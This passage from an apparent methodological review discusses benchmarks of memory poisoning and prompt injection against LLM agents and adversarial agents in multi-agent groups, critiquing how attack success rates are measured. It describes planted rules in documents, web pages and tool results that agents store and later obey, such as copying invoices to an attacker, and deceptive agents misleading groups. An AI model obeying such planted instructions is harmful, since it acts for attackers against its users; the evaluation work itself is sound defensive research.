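A separate paper, also called *MemPoison* (Hongtao Wang, Yu Chen and colleagues, 2026), presents an attack on memory systems that extract and rewrite what they store, and reports success rates of up to 95%. That figure is the best result of one trigger-based attack, while the 63% above is an average over a benchmark. Anyone citing a "MemPoison" result should name the authors.

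### When the user asks the agent to adopt a rule

*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests cross-session injection, where an instruction from one session affects a decision in another. Its 288 cases combine 24 attack templates with 12 work settings. In 192 cases the hostile rule is in a document or other content, and in the other 96 it comes from a collaborator with little authority. The possible victims are the user, the project owner and outsiders, such as the company that should have received a payment.

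In the first session, the agent meets the rule and the software checks whether it is now in memory. The software then removes the hostile content and gives the agent a legitimate task in a new session. When the rule came from content and the agent had kept it in memory, OpenClaw followed it in 75% or 76% of cases, depending on the model, and Claude Code in 59% or 63%. In 56% of cases on average, the agent followed the rule, completed the legitimate task and showed no sign of trouble, such as repeating the same steps, so a user who checked only whether the task was finished would have noticed nothing wrong.

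However, the first session makes storage unusually likely, because the user asks the agent to adopt a workflow convention, and the agent gets one follow-up request if the rule doesn't enter memory. OpenClaw stored the rules from content 83% of the time with GPT-5 and 75% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with its average write success of 34% in MPBench. The models and payloads also differ, but the request to adopt a convention probably explains part of the gap. The scenario is realistic, since employees do ask assistants to follow the rules in a shared document, but the results are weak evidence of how often an agent would store those rules if it were only asked to summarise the document.

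Wang, Feng and colleagues also ran smaller experiments with a single exposure. In one, a web page contained a request for Claude Code, running on Claude Haiku 5.5, to remember to rank a poor product first. The agent stored the rule in 60% of cases when it appeared as text and in 52.5% when it appeared in an image. In a new session, the agent ranked the product first in 42.5% of the text cases and 40% of the image cases, compared with 2.5% after a clean image. In a few of these cases, a check had found no such rule in memory, so the check may have missed some records, or the influence may have reached the new session another way.

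### What an injection design must state

Two attack rates are hard to compare unless both studies report at least five choices:

- **Channel.** The report should say who appears to be speaking, how the text reaches the agent, and whether the agent or the test software writes the record. It should also say whether the user asked the agent to remember anything.
- **Time of insertion.** A record planted before the genuine one may lose to it in a store that prefers new information, while one planted afterwards may replace it. The delay before the test matters too. In *MemHarmBench*, four unrelated sessions between the attack and the test lowered the share of cases in which Claude Code followed the rule by five points.
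- **Number of insertions.** *AgentPoison* can work with one record, whereas MINJA uses 10 or 15 attack queries for each target. Repeated attempts and follow-up requests count as well, and so does each piece of a combined attack.
- **Prior contents of the store.** *MemoryDojo* normally starts with an empty store, where the planted record has no rivals. Old attacks can also get in the way of new ones. When Dong and colleagues attacked a store that already held records from another attack, success fell from 50% to 30% on one set of patient records and from 87% to 70% on another.
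- **Attacker knowledge.** An attacker may know the embedding model, the answering model or the likely subject of later requests, and may be able to rehearse on similar systems. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InjecMEM*, allow the attacker one interaction and no access to the store, which sounds like a weak attacker. But they also give the attacker full access to the answering model's internals. When they prepared one attack for several model families at once, it worked mostly on the models they had prepared it for.

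## Placing adversarial agents in a group

An attacker cannot change the invoicing email after sending it, but an adversarial agent takes part in the group's work, so it can repeat a false claim, answer objections and change tactics. The hostile agents tested in *AEP* (2026), a paper on a communication protocol, behave like ordinary collaborators until another agent contacts them, and then return false results. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that such an agent can ignore or delay a task. If the group shares a memory store, the agent can leave records that the others will read after it has gone.

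### Faulty and adversarial agents

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, distinguish two kinds of unreliable agent. A faulty agent follows the protocol but gives wrong answers through error or lack of ability. An adversarial agent departs from the protocol, for example by giving wrong answers on purpose or telling different neighbours different things. Computer scientists call both kinds Byzantine, after a 1982 problem about generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors. Lee and colleagues use "honest" for every agent that isn't adversarial, including faulty ones.

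A defence that works against faulty agents can fail against adversarial ones. For example, if agents report how confident they are, a faulty agent may admit doubt, but an adversarial agent can claim to be certain.

Lee and colleagues limit the number of unreliable agents around each reliable one. Let $B$ be the set of faulty and adversarial agents, and let $N_i$ be the neighbours with which agent $i$ exchanges messages. The set $B$ is F-local if

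$$|N_i \cap B| \le F \quad \text{for every agent } i \notin B$$

In a group of seven where every agent talks to every other, three bad agents give each of the others three bad neighbours, so the limit $F$ on bad neighbours must be at least 3. In a star, where all messages pass through one hub, a bad hub gives each of the others only one bad neighbour but controls every message they receive. The limit therefore needs a condition on the network. In Lee and colleagues' protocol, each agent scores its neighbours' answers and discards up to $F$ that it rates below its own. The network must have enough links that no agent is cut off when every agent does this. A star fails this condition because each outer agent has only one neighbour.

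It is hard to know whether a real group stays within the limit. Lee and colleagues set $F$ to 3 for a group of four strong models, two weak ones and one adversarial agent. But the strong models got about a fifth of the maths problems wrong, which made them faulty on those problems by the definition above. On a hard problem, an agent may therefore have more than three faulty neighbours.

### Group size and warnings

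A tester has to choose how many agents are adversarial, where they sit in the network, and which agents can talk to each other. The tester also decides whether a script or a language model controls the adversarial agents, whether they always deceive, and whether the honest agents are warned. Several of these choices change the result even when no adversarial agent is present.

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of agents to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. Each honest agent starts with a random number. In each of up to 50 rounds, every agent broadcasts a proposal with a reason and votes on whether to stop. The group succeeds if two-thirds of all agents vote to stop while every honest agent holds the same number, and at least one honest agent started with that number. No number is better than any other, so agents gain nothing by insisting on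 their own.

Without any adversarial agents, groups succeeded in 41.6% of 600 runs. The rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. With Qwen3-14B, the better of the two models, groups succeeded in 75.4% of runs when the prompt didn't mention adversarial agents and 59.1% when it warned that there might be some. A control run without adversarial agents therefore needs the same group size and the same warning as the run with them.

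Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four adversarial agents to eight honest ones, with 25 runs for each number. Even one sharply reduced success. Groups mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on an invalid result. However, adding agents also enlarges the group and makes the voting rule stricter. If the adversarial agents never vote to stop, stopping takes six of the eight honest votes with one adversary, but all eight with three or four. Agents that did nothing would have the same effect on the number of honest votes needed.

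The honest agents' prompt may also have caused some of the timeouts. One rule in it requires all agents to propose the same number for the group to win, while another passage requires this only of the honest agents. An agent that followed the first rule would keep going as long as any agent disagreed.

### Deception and position

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) tests cooperation with the Stag Hunt game. Four agents each broadcast one word and then choose to hunt stag or hare. If all four choose stag, each earns 10 points. Otherwise, those who chose stag earn nothing. Hare always earns 3. The adversarial agent broadcasts "stag" and then chooses hare. Each condition had 20 games of five rounds. In the first four rows of the table, every agent sees every message. The figures are percentages.

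| Condition | Rounds in which all four chose stag | Honest choices that were stag |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial agent | 77 | 89 |
| One that always deceives | 0 | 50 |
| Two that always deceive | 0 | 43 |
| One that deceives half the time | 12 | 61 |
| Star, no adversarial agent | 0 | 24 |
| Star, adversarial agent at the edge | 0 | 28 |
| Star, adversarial agent at the hub | 0 | 13 |

When an agent always chooses hare, the rules of the game guarantee a zero in the first column. An agent that openly announced "hare" would produce the same zero, so this column can't show the effect of deception.

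The second column is more informative, but a high figure isn't necessarily good. Once one agent always chooses hare, the others earn nothing by choosing stag. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to hare permanently after the first betrayal, and models of this type earned 2.42 points a round. Qwen and Llama kept trying to cooperate, and models of that type earned 0.45. A test that scored only cooperation would rank the exploited models as more robust.

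Occasional deception worked more slowly than constant deception. With occasional deception, honest agents chose stag 97% of the time in the first round and 48% in the fifth. With constant deception, the rate fell from 98% to 43% by the second round. A single-round test would have missed both declines.

In El Mir and colleagues' star network, an adversarial agent clearly made things worse only when it was at the hub. They conclude more generally that a star network multiplies the harm done by an adversarial agent, but their control doesn't support this for an agent at the edge, because honest agents chose stag 24% of the time in a star with no adversarial agent.

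In these stars, the agents knew they couldn't see every message. When El Mir and colleagues hid the same messages without telling them, agents in a star with no adversarial agent chose stag 88% of the time. This shorter prompt also left out the number of players, which may explain part of the difference. Even when the agents could see everything, cooperation rose from 82% to 100% with the shorter prompt.

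### Six bad agents in seven

The classical theory of Byzantine faults requires fewer than a third of the agents to be faulty. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that groups of language models can withstand six malicious agents out of seven. They placed one to six malicious agents in networks of several shapes, such as chains, trees and stars, and gave each group ten maths questions and ten safety questions. With six malicious agents, the groups answered 70% to 90% of the maths questions correctly.

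The "malicious" agents were GPT-3.5-turbo with a prompt that told them to be helpful and solve the problem step by step. The honest agent was GPT-4o-mini. By the definitions above, the malicious agents were at worst faulty, and they weren't even wrong most of the time. Before any discussion, the average accuracy of the seven agents was between 63% and 71%, depending on the network. Let $p$ be the accuracy of the six and $q$ that of the honest agent. For the lowest average,

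$$\frac{6p + q}{7} = 0.629, \quad q \le 1 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \ge 0.57$$

So the six agents got at least 57% of the questions right. If they had always been wrong, the average across all seven agents could not have exceeded about 14%. Zheng and colleagues contrast these groups with "traditional agents", which tolerate only two or three malicious members. But Zheng and colleagues wrote the traditional agents' answers themselves, and made the malicious agents' answers always wrong.

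The agents did worse on the safety questions, with average accuracy between 23% and 34% before discussion. The group's score then depended heavily on the network. It was 10% in a star with a malicious hub and 90% in a star with the honest agent at the hub. All ten questions were harmless but sounded dangerous, such as how to kill someone in a video game, so the weaker agents may have been too cautious.

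Zheng and colleagues' own voting method produced a more impressive result, with every network answering every question correctly despite six bad agents. The agents' average accuracy before discussion was 14.29%, or one in seven, as would be expected if the one honest agent was always right and the other six were always wrong. In that case, the honest agent could have answered every question correctly alone, so the score measures whether the method can pick out the one correct answer among seven.

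The method estimates a model's confidence with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. That may work when the weaker models are honestly mistaken, but an attacker running its own model could falsify what it reports. Lee and colleagues tested a version that uses self-reported confidence, with one adversarial agent that always reported certainty. In a fully connected group, the strong agents' accuracy fell from 81% to 50% on 100 maths problems, and from 78% to zero on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

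Lee and colleagues' protocol, in which each agent judges its neighbours' answers for itself, held up much better. Strong agents went from 81% to 78% on the 100 problems and from 74% to 67% on AIME. They also tested four GPT-5.6-sol agents alongside three adversarial ones on another competition, HMMT-25. Each honest agent solved every problem before the discussion, and a majority of them were right on 93% of the problems afterwards. These tests show that the protocol limits the harm from talking to adversarial agents, but not that agents benefit from talking. Tests of smaller open models on the MATH-500 benchmark provide some evidence of a benefit, with strong agents improving from 68% to about 71% and weak ones from about 43% to between 55% and 60%.

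A test that reports each agent's accuracy alone, and the group's accuracy without adversarial agents, lets readers tell these cases apart.

### The silent-agent control

Replacing an honest agent with an adversarial one also removes a helper, so a fall in accuracy could come from the lost help, the hostile behaviour or both. Adding the adversarial agent instead, as in the number-agreement game, keeps all the honest agents but makes the group larger.

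A silent agent can separate the two effects. It takes the same place in the group and receives the same messages, but sends no messages, casts no votes and writes no records. Let $A_H$, $A_S$ and $A_X$ be the group's accuracy when that place is held by an honest, a silent and an adversarial agent. Then

$$A_H - A_X = (A_H - A_S) + (A_S - A_X)$$

The first bracket is the loss of help and the second is the harm from hostile behaviour. In this invented example, two teams of four agents each answer 100 questions about a company's suppliers:

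| Fourth agent | Team A: correct answers | Team B: correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 84 | 80 |
| Silent | 66 | 78 |
| Adversarial | 60 | 62 |

Team B looks more robust in total, losing 18 points to the adversarial agent compared with Team A's 24, but hostile behaviour accounts for 16 of Team B's lost points and only 6 of Team A's. Team A's other 18 points come from losing a helper, perhaps because only the fourth agent could search the archive. Team A needs a second agent that can search the archive, and Team B needs better protection against deception.

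Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, list failure to respond among the things a bad agent may do. The first bracket is therefore also the harm an attacker could do by staying silent, and a report should give both brackets. The tester also has to decide whether silent agents count towards the total in a vote. If they do, as in the two-thirds rule above, their silence can block a decision.

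The second bracket can be negative, meaning that the group does better with the "adversarial" agent than with a silent one. This would suggest that the agent isn't very adversarial.

The ability of the replaced agent matters too. On 30 maths problems, Lee and colleagues kept four strong agents and replaced the two weak ones with adversarial agents, raising the number of adversarial agents from one to three. With the confidence-based method in a fully connected group, accuracy rose from 33% to 60%. The sample is small, and the swap removed weak agents as well as adding attackers, so the result doesn't show that more attackers make a group safer.

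### When the agent plays its part badly

A scripted adversary does the same thing every time, so its behaviour is easy to reproduce, but it can't respond when another agent objects. Jo and Park, for example, had ordinary models answer questions, then inserted advertisements into the answers and changed some of the numbers. Other scripted agents judged the answers, giving full marks to the altered ones and zero to the honest ones.

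A language model told to play the hostile role can respond to the other agents, but it may refuse, forget the role after a few turns or argue badly. Any of these failures will make the group look robust. The style of attack also matters. *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on groups of agents, notes that an agent producing contradictory or nonsensical output is easier to detect than one that persuades.

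*When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (Ahn and Chang, 2026) tests an attack in which one of three debating agents argues for a chosen wrong answer. The team switched to that answer on only 2.4% of the MMLU-Pro questions (difficult exam questions) and 18.1% of the TruthfulQA questions (about common misconceptions) that it had answered correctly without an attacker. All three agents ran on GPT-5.4-nano, a small model. The low rates could mean that the honest agents were careful or that the attacker argued poorly. Switching all three agents to a stronger model would change both factors, so it is better to keep the attacker's model fixed while varying the honest agents' model.

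The tester should also record how often the hostile agent did what its role required. Excluding runs in which it refused can bias the result, since a model may refuse most often on the most harmful tasks. Reporting the result both for all runs and for only those in which the agent complied shows how much refusals affect it.

### Groups that share a memory store

Few tests combine an adversarial agent with a persistent store that several agents read. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) covered work up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for threats that last across sessions. *MemoryDojo* and others have since filled that gap for single agents. In the agreement and coordination games above, agents start each run with no memory of earlier runs.

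Ahn and Chang's main experiment, from November 2026, comes closest to a full test. Three agents debate each question for two rounds and then vote. They work through ten questions with a memory store that starts empty, then reach the target question. The adversarial agent can't write to the store directly. It helps the team answer earlier questions correctly but slips false guidance into up to three of the discussions. The software saves a discussion if the team's answer was right, and later shows all the agents the three most similar saved discussions.

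The table gives the attack success rate, which covers only the target questions that the team answered correctly in a clean run. It is the percentage of those questions on which the team switched to the attacker's chosen wrong answer. MedMCQA is a set of medical exam questions.

| Condition | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker present, no poisoned record | 3.6 | 18.1 | 11.9 |
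| Poisoned record, honest agent in the attacker's place | 22.9 | 60.2 | 49.3 |
| Poisoned record and attacker present | 32.5 | 79.5 | 79.1 |

The record alone did more harm than the attacker alone. Ahn and Chang also measured storage, retrieval and the effect on answers separately. The poisoned discussion reached the store in at least 98% of cases, and the software then retrieved it in at least 86%. Once retrieved, it led to the wrong answer 38% of the time on MMLU-Pro, where agents can often work out the answer themselves, and more than 80% of the time on the other two sets.

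The difference between the last two rows still includes the effect of losing an honest agent. When an attacker votes for the wrong answer, only one of the two honest agents has to be misled to create a wrong majority, compared with two when all three agents are honest. A test with a silent third agent would help show how much of the increase comes from the attacker's arguments and vote. The attacker also knows the target question in advance, and the software checks each answer against an official key, which a deployed team would not have, before saving the discussion.

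*MAPLE-Guard* (2026) tests a defence in groups of eight agents, three of them attackers, with persistent memory over three rounds. Its main measure counts the final outputs for which an honest agent retrieved poisoned memory and failed the task. Some of those agents might have failed anyway, so attributing the failures to the poisoning requires a control run without poisoning.

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes no adversarial agent, but it logs every write and retrieval. Six agents share a store for six rounds, and some receive false information from their sources. A separate reader then answers questions from the store alone. When the store held one false belief and nothing true to contradict it, the reader repeated it 97% to 99% of the time. This is close to the worst case, because the reader has no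 other source to check.

Li and colleagues also stopped the agents from reading the store, so they could no longer repeat one another's claims. With Claude Opus 5, the number of claims per run fell from 8.3 to 2.2, but the total number of false records barely changed, from 28 to 27. Repetition had made existing falsehoods look more widely supported. An adversarial agent might exploit this if the memory system accepts claims because several agents support them, though Li and colleagues did not test that. A rule admitting only claims from authoritative sources kept out a false claim labelled as web text, but when the same claim was labelled as coming from an official register, the reader adopted it 70% of the time. An adversarial agent that can label its own sources could exploit this weakness too.

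A fuller test would combine Ahn and Chang's hostile participant with Li and colleagues' logging, and would need several further features:

- **Separate agents.** In a robot system examined in *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), one model call chose the actions of both robots. An instruction planted in one robot's observations could therefore affect the other without passing through a message or a stored record. Each agent needs its own model call and a fresh context window in each session.
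- **Separate channels.** *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) contaminates only the first of four agents, so any contamination in the others must have crossed between agents. But it could have crossed through shared records, tool calls or messages. Closing one channel at a time would show which. The tester has to check shared files too, because *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that used them to pass on harmful goals when their memory interface was switched off.
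- **Six conditions.** The store should be either clean or poisoned, and the attacker's place should go to an honest, a silent or an adversarial agent. These six combinations separate the effects of the record, the lost help and the attacker's presence.
- **Useful records from honest agents.** Some target questions should depend on information that only another agent stored. Otherwise a group whose members ignore the shared store will get the best score.

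## What an attack success rate measures

Ahn and Chang count an attack on a debating team as successful when the team switches to the attacker's answer. Other papers also report an attack success rate (ASR) but count earlier events, sometimes before the agent has done anything wrong. The table compares four definitions.

| Source | What counts as a success | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues (MPBench) | The store holds the attacker's instruction, in any wording | All attacks |
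| Yang and colleagues (*MemoryDojo*) | The agent does what the attacker wants in the session where it reads the payload | All runs |
| Zhao and colleagues | The memory manager selects a poisoned record for the answering model | All attacked rows |
| *MemForm* | With poisoned memory, the agent gives the attacker's answer | Questions the agent answers as intended both with no memory and with clean memory |

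These definitions can give very different figures for the same agent. Suppose a tester runs the invoicing attack 100 times. In each run, the agent reads the email in one session, and the user asks for an invoice in a later one. The agent obeys the email immediately in 20 runs. The false preference enters the store in 60 runs, reaches the answering model in 45, and leads the agent to copy the later invoice to the attacker in 27. Without the attack, the agent handles the same 90 invoices correctly with no memory and with clean memory, including the 27 that it copies to the attacker when attacked. In the order of the table, the attack success rate is 60%, 20%, 45% or 30% (27 of the 90).

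A filter on writes should lower the first of these figures, while a more careful answering model may lower only the last. *From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (Zou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses "attack success rate" in two senses. For most of the paper, it means the share of paired runs in which the agent succeeds with clean memory and fails with attacked memory, but in the MPBench runs it means write success.

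Papers also define "retrieval success" differently. Yang and colleagues count the later sessions in which the retrieved records contain some of the payload, whether or not the agent acts on it. Dash and colleagues count responses that follow the stored instruction, and only after a successful write. An agent that always retrieves the payload but always ignores it would score 100% under Yang's definition and zero under Dash's.

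### From a stored record to an action

The two rates in MPBench can be multiplied to give an end-to-end rate, the share of all attacks that lead to the behaviour the attacker wanted:

$$P(\text{stored and followed}) = P(\text{stored}) \times P(\text{followed} \mid \text{stored})$$

OpenClaw stored 67.89% of the instructions that wait for a common user reply, but only 18.25% of the direct instructions to save something. Judged by write success, the delayed instruction is nearly four times as effective. But OpenClaw later followed only 13.79% of the stored delayed instructions, compared with 44.23% of the stored direct ones:

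$$0.6789 \times 0.1379 = 0.094 \qquad 0.1825 \times 0.4423 = 0.081$$

The end-to-end rates are therefore close, at 9.4% and 8.1%, but the attacks fail at different steps. Most direct instructions never reach the store, while most delayed ones reach it but have no effect. On HERMES, the same calculation gives 70.5% for the delayed instruction and 36.8% for the direct one.

The order of multiplying and averaging matters. Zou and colleagues calculate the end-to-end rate for each type of attack, then average the results. For OpenClaw, this gives 5.3%, whereas multiplying its average write success by the average rate at which it follows stored attacks gives 6.0%. The gap is small here, but it could be large if agents most often ignored the attacks that were easiest to store.

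The two agents also differ more in their end-to-end rates than in how often they stored instructions. HERMES stored instructions about twice as often as OpenClaw, but on the five types of attack that both can receive, its average end-to-end rate was 44%, about eight times OpenClaw's.

Even an end-to-end rate applies only when the user makes a request related to the attack. OpenClaw's 9.4% is the risk given such a request, which a user might make every day or never.

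### One payload, many later sessions

*MemoryDojo* measures what happens over a series of later requests, some related to the attack and some not. Yang and colleagues built its 155 trajectories from 97 AgentDojo tasks. In 93 of them, all the tasks come from one setting, such as banking or travel. Another 31 mix tasks from all four settings, and the last 31 repeat these mixed trajectories after a history of ordinary LongMemEval conversations that averages 48 sessions. Not counting that history, each trajectory has 3 to 60 task sessions. Yang and colleagues first ran every sequence without an attack to check that earlier tasks didn't make later ones impossible.

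The attacker adds one payload to one tool result, normally in the first session, and does nothing more. Each setting has a fixed, easily recognised aim, such as transferring ten dollars to a certain account or recommending a certain hotel. After the session, a judge model checks the store for the payload. It counts exact copies, reworded versions and fragments as successful writes, so a high write success rate can include fragments too incomplete to do harm.

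Yang and colleagues then measure two outcomes. Later-task success is the percentage of all later sessions in which the agent carries out the attacker's aim. The share of trajectories affected is the percentage of trajectories in which this happens at least once. The table covers the 93 single-setting trajectories, run with GPT-5.6-Luna. Each cell gives the result for ordinary payloads first, then for payloads that an optimiser revised for that memory system in a separate practice environment.

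| System | Stored | Obeyed at once | Retrieved later | Obeyed once retrieved | Later-task success | Trajectories affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99 / 98 | 25 / 19 | 90 / 93 | 23 / 47 | 21 / 44 | 46 / 71 |
| Graphiti | 98 / 100 | 23 / 4 | 33 / 31 | 23 / 30 | 8 / 9 | 25 / 30 |
| Letta | 99 / 96 | 24 / 26 | 65 / 72 | 24 / 64 | 15 / 46 | 17 / 51 |
| Mem0 | 61 / 77 | 21 / 10 | 57 / 72 | 14 / 29 | 8 / 21 | 15 / 40 |
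| Memora | 98 / 99 | 23 / 25 | 86 / 93 | 24 / 32 | 20 / 30 | 39 / 67 |

Later-task success should equal retrieval success multiplied by the rate of obedience once the payload is retrieved. For A-MEM with ordinary payloads,

$$0.898 \times 0.234 = 0.210$$

which matches the reported 21.0%. The match would fail if agents sometimes did what the attacker wanted without retrieving the payload, for example by recommending the hotel on its merits. It holds to rounding in every row, with both kinds of payload, so such coincidences were absent or very rare.

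The second column shows immediate obedience, which the paper calls the attack success rate. It can move in the opposite direction from later-task success. With Mem0, optimising the payloads cut immediate obedience from 21% to 10% but raised later-task success from 8% to 21%. A test that ended with the first session would have made the optimised payloads look weaker.

The same measure can also make comparisons between models misleading. When Yang and colleagues ran the optimised payloads on GPT-5.4-mini with Mem0, the agent obeyed immediately in 65% of runs but obeyed in only 2% of later sessions. Compared with GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.6-Luna looks much safer if judged by immediate obedience but much less safe if judged by later behaviour.

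The factors in the product help show where optimisation had its effect. With Letta, the retrieval rate rose only from 65% to 72%, but the rate at which the agent obeyed a retrieved payload rose from 24% to 64%. Most of the increase in attack success therefore came from the agent's response to payloads it was already retrieving. With Mem0, more payloads survived extraction and the agent obeyed them more often. With Graphiti, the attack success rate changed little because search still returned the payload in fewer than a third of later sessions.

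A high retrieval rate doesn't guarantee that the agent will act on the payload. With GLM-5.3-Flash as the model, Letta retrieved some of the optimised payload in every later session, but the agent acted on it in only 15% of those sessions.

### Persistence and propagation

A payload can remain available through persistence or propagation. In persistence, the agent retrieves a record from the original attack. In propagation, it retrieves a record that a later session created or rewrote and that contains the payload. In the invoice case, the stored preference persists, and a new note saying "the last invoice went out with the usual copy" propagates it.

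Yang and colleagues separate original records from propagated ones by comparing the store before and after the attack session. Any record that gained payload content in that session counts as original. For each later session that retrieved the payload, they then check whether the agent received original records, propagated ones or both. For A-MEM with ordinary payloads, 60% of these sessions had only original records, 8% only propagated ones and 32% both.

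With optimised payloads, the share of A-MEM's retrievals containing propagated records rose from 40% to 63%. The share rose in all five systems, by 15 to 31 percentage points. Yang and colleagues suggest that an instruction looks like an established requirement when several records repeat it.

But obedience could also be the cause of the propagation, since obeying the payload can itself create new records. More obedience would then produce more propagated records, even if these had no further effect. Blocking writes to the store after the attack would help separate the two explanations. If obedience stayed just as high, the propagated records would have mattered little.

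### A store with a history

Yang and colleagues ran the 31 mixed trajectories with and without an earlier history, which directly tests how that history affects an attack. The payload's aim belongs to only one of the four settings, and each trajectory runs once for each aim, so only a quarter of the later tasks are in the setting the attacker intended. Agents also carried out the aim in other settings, but less often. With Letta and no earlier history, the attack's success rate on later tasks was 38% in the intended setting and 6% outside it.

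The next table gives percentages without and with the LongMemEval history.

| System | Retrieved later | Later-task success | Trajectories affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0 / 38.0 | 8.2 / 4.7 | 46.8 / 31.5 |
| Graphiti | 13.2 / 5.3 | 2.7 / 1.5 | 25.0 / 12.9 |
| Letta | 55.7 / 7.9 | 14.3 / 0.0 | 37.9 / 0.0 |
| Mem0 | 38.0 / 19.4 | 6.4 / 2.6 | 32.3 / 21.8 |
| Memora | 74.4 / 44.2 | 8.4 / 5.3 | 60.5 / 45.2 |

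With existing memories, Letta went from the highest later-task success to zero, although it still stored some of the payload in 96% of runs. A benchmark that measured only writes would have shown almost no change. Yang and colleagues think the existing memories affected what Letta promoted to its core block, the part of memory included in every session. This fits the results without a history, where Letta's later-task success stayed at about 15% for over 30 sessions after the attack, while it declined in the other systems.

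For A-MEM and Memora, the share of retrieved payloads that the agent obeyed stayed at about 12%. Almost all of the decline in their attack success rates therefore came from the payload being retrieved less often, because hundreds of ordinary messages could be retrieved instead.

A history does not weaken every attack equally. In a separate test on the single-setting trajectories, Yang and colleagues inserted the optimised payload halfway through instead of in the first session. Later-task success fell from 46% to 7% with Letta but rose from 21% to 25% with Mem0. Inserting the payload halfway also leaves fewer later sessions to affect, all fairly close to the attack, so this test changes more than the store's contents.

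### The effect of trajectory length

With the LongMemEval history, each of Memora's 31 trajectories ran once for each of four attacker aims. This gave 124 runs with 2,596 later sessions in total. The agent carried out the attacker's aim in 138 of those sessions, a later-task success rate of 5.32%. Those 138 sessions were spread over 56 runs, so the attack affected 45.16% of runs.

A longer trajectory gives a stored payload more chances. If the agent acted on it with an independent probability $p$ in each of $n$ later sessions, the chance of at least one success would be

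$$1-(1-p)^n$$

At 5.32% per session, the attack would affect about 20% of trajectories with four later sessions and 96% of those with 59. A tester could therefore raise the share of affected trajectories by adding tasks, without changing the agent or the attack.

The sessions are not independent. Given the actual trajectory lengths, the formula predicts that about 59% of trajectories would be affected, well above the measured 45%. The successes must be concentrated in some trajectories, perhaps because the payload survived better there or the later tasks suited it.

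The two measures can also rank systems differently. With optimised payloads in the single-setting test, Letta had slightly higher later-task success than A-MEM (46% compared with 44%), but the attack affected far fewer of its trajectories (51% compared with 71%). When an attack worked on Letta, it seems to have worked in nearly every later session. The share of trajectories affected matters more when a single success does the damage, as with a leaked password, while later-task success matters more when the harm adds up, as with a small transfer that the agent could repeat every day. Readers need the trajectory lengths to interpret either figure.

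### Poisoning without a false record

*MemForm* uses controlled pairs of memories to test how memory formation can go wrong. It covers five kinds of intervention, three of which use only true records. Suppose a support assistant should merge two customer tickets only if their account and order numbers match, and an attacker wants it to skip that check.

| What changes | Clean condition | Poisoned condition |
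|---|---|---|
| Content of the memory | The correct rule | A rule to merge regardless |
| Evidence | Four true records | One of the same records and three invented ones |
| Scope | Six true records that show when to merge and when not to | Six true records that make merging look suitable in more cases |
| Selection | Four of nine true records | Another four of the same nine, with one in common |
| Order of consolidation | Six true records, ending with those that favour the correct rule | The same six, ending with those that favour merging |

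The first intervention writes the memory directly. In the others, a language model turns the records into a rule of at most 120 words, then answers questions using only that rule, so it cannot use anything the rule leaves out.

A language model wrote the scenarios, and a program assembled the paired conditions to control the intended difference between them. Two reviewers checked all 1,016 cases, and the team regenerated 48 of them. Nobody chose or removed cases based on whether the attack worked, which avoids the bias of keeping only successful attacks. The success rates still don't estimate how often such attacks occur in real use.

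On eligible multiple-choice questions, changing only the order of events led Claude Sonnet 5 to give the attacker's answer 37% of the time and Gemini 3.7 Flash 95% of the time. An attacker would need to influence when events reach the memory system, for example by delaying some tool results, but would not need to falsify any events.

The clean order in this comparison is favourable because it ends with the records that support the right answer, so *MemForm* also tried random orders. On the same eligible questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the intended answer 77.5% of the time with random orders and 42.1% with the poisoned order. Random orders thus caused more than a third as many departures from the clean result as the poisoned order did, although nobody had chosen them to do harm. Comparing the poisoned order with random orders therefore gives a better estimate of the attacker's effect than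 comparing it with the clean order.

The attack success rate also depends on how the memory system updates its rule. *MemForm* compared four methods on questions that were eligible under all of them. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the attack succeeded 53.7% of the time when the model merged one record at a time, 99.3% when it gave newer records more weight, and 0% when it considered all the records together. In a separate test of a store that kept every record without consolidating them, insertion order changed none of the answers in 209 cases.

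### Questions that are eligible

*MemForm*'s attack success rate covers only eligible questions. Let $B(M,q)$ be the agent's answer to question $q$ with memory $M$. Let $y_r$ be the intended answer, $y_p$ the attacker's answer, $M_c$ the clean memory and $M_p$ the poisoned one. The set of eligible questions is

$$Q_{\text{elig}} = \{q : y_r \ne y_p,\; B(\varnothing,q)=y_r,\; B(M_c,q)=y_r\}$$

where $\varnothing$ means no memory. The attack success rate and the coverage are

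$$\text{ASR} = \frac{|\{q\in Q_{\text{elig}} : B(M_p,q)=y_p\}|}{|Q_{\text{elig}}|} \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{|Q_{\text{elig}}|}{|\{q : y_r\ne y_p\}|}$$

The first eligibility condition removes questions for which the attacker's target answer is correct. The other two remove questions that the agent gets wrong without any attack. Without those two conditions, an assistant that merges every pair of tickets, attacked or not, would appear highly vulnerable to attack.

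These conditions also exclude many of the questions people use memory for. The invoice case can be eligible, because an agent with no memory would normally send the invoice only to the client. But if Orla asks where her choir rehearses, an agent with no memory cannot answer, so the question is excluded even if a poisoned record would reliably produce the wrong address. *MemForm* measures whether bad memory corrupts something the agent could already do without memory, and it needs a companion test for facts that only memory can supply.

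The table shows percentages averaged over the five interventions. The last column is the number of successful attacks on eligible questions divided by the number of all questions on which the intended answer and the attacker's answer differ.

| Model | ASR, multiple choice | ASR, free-form | Coverage, free-form | Successes out of all questions, free-form |
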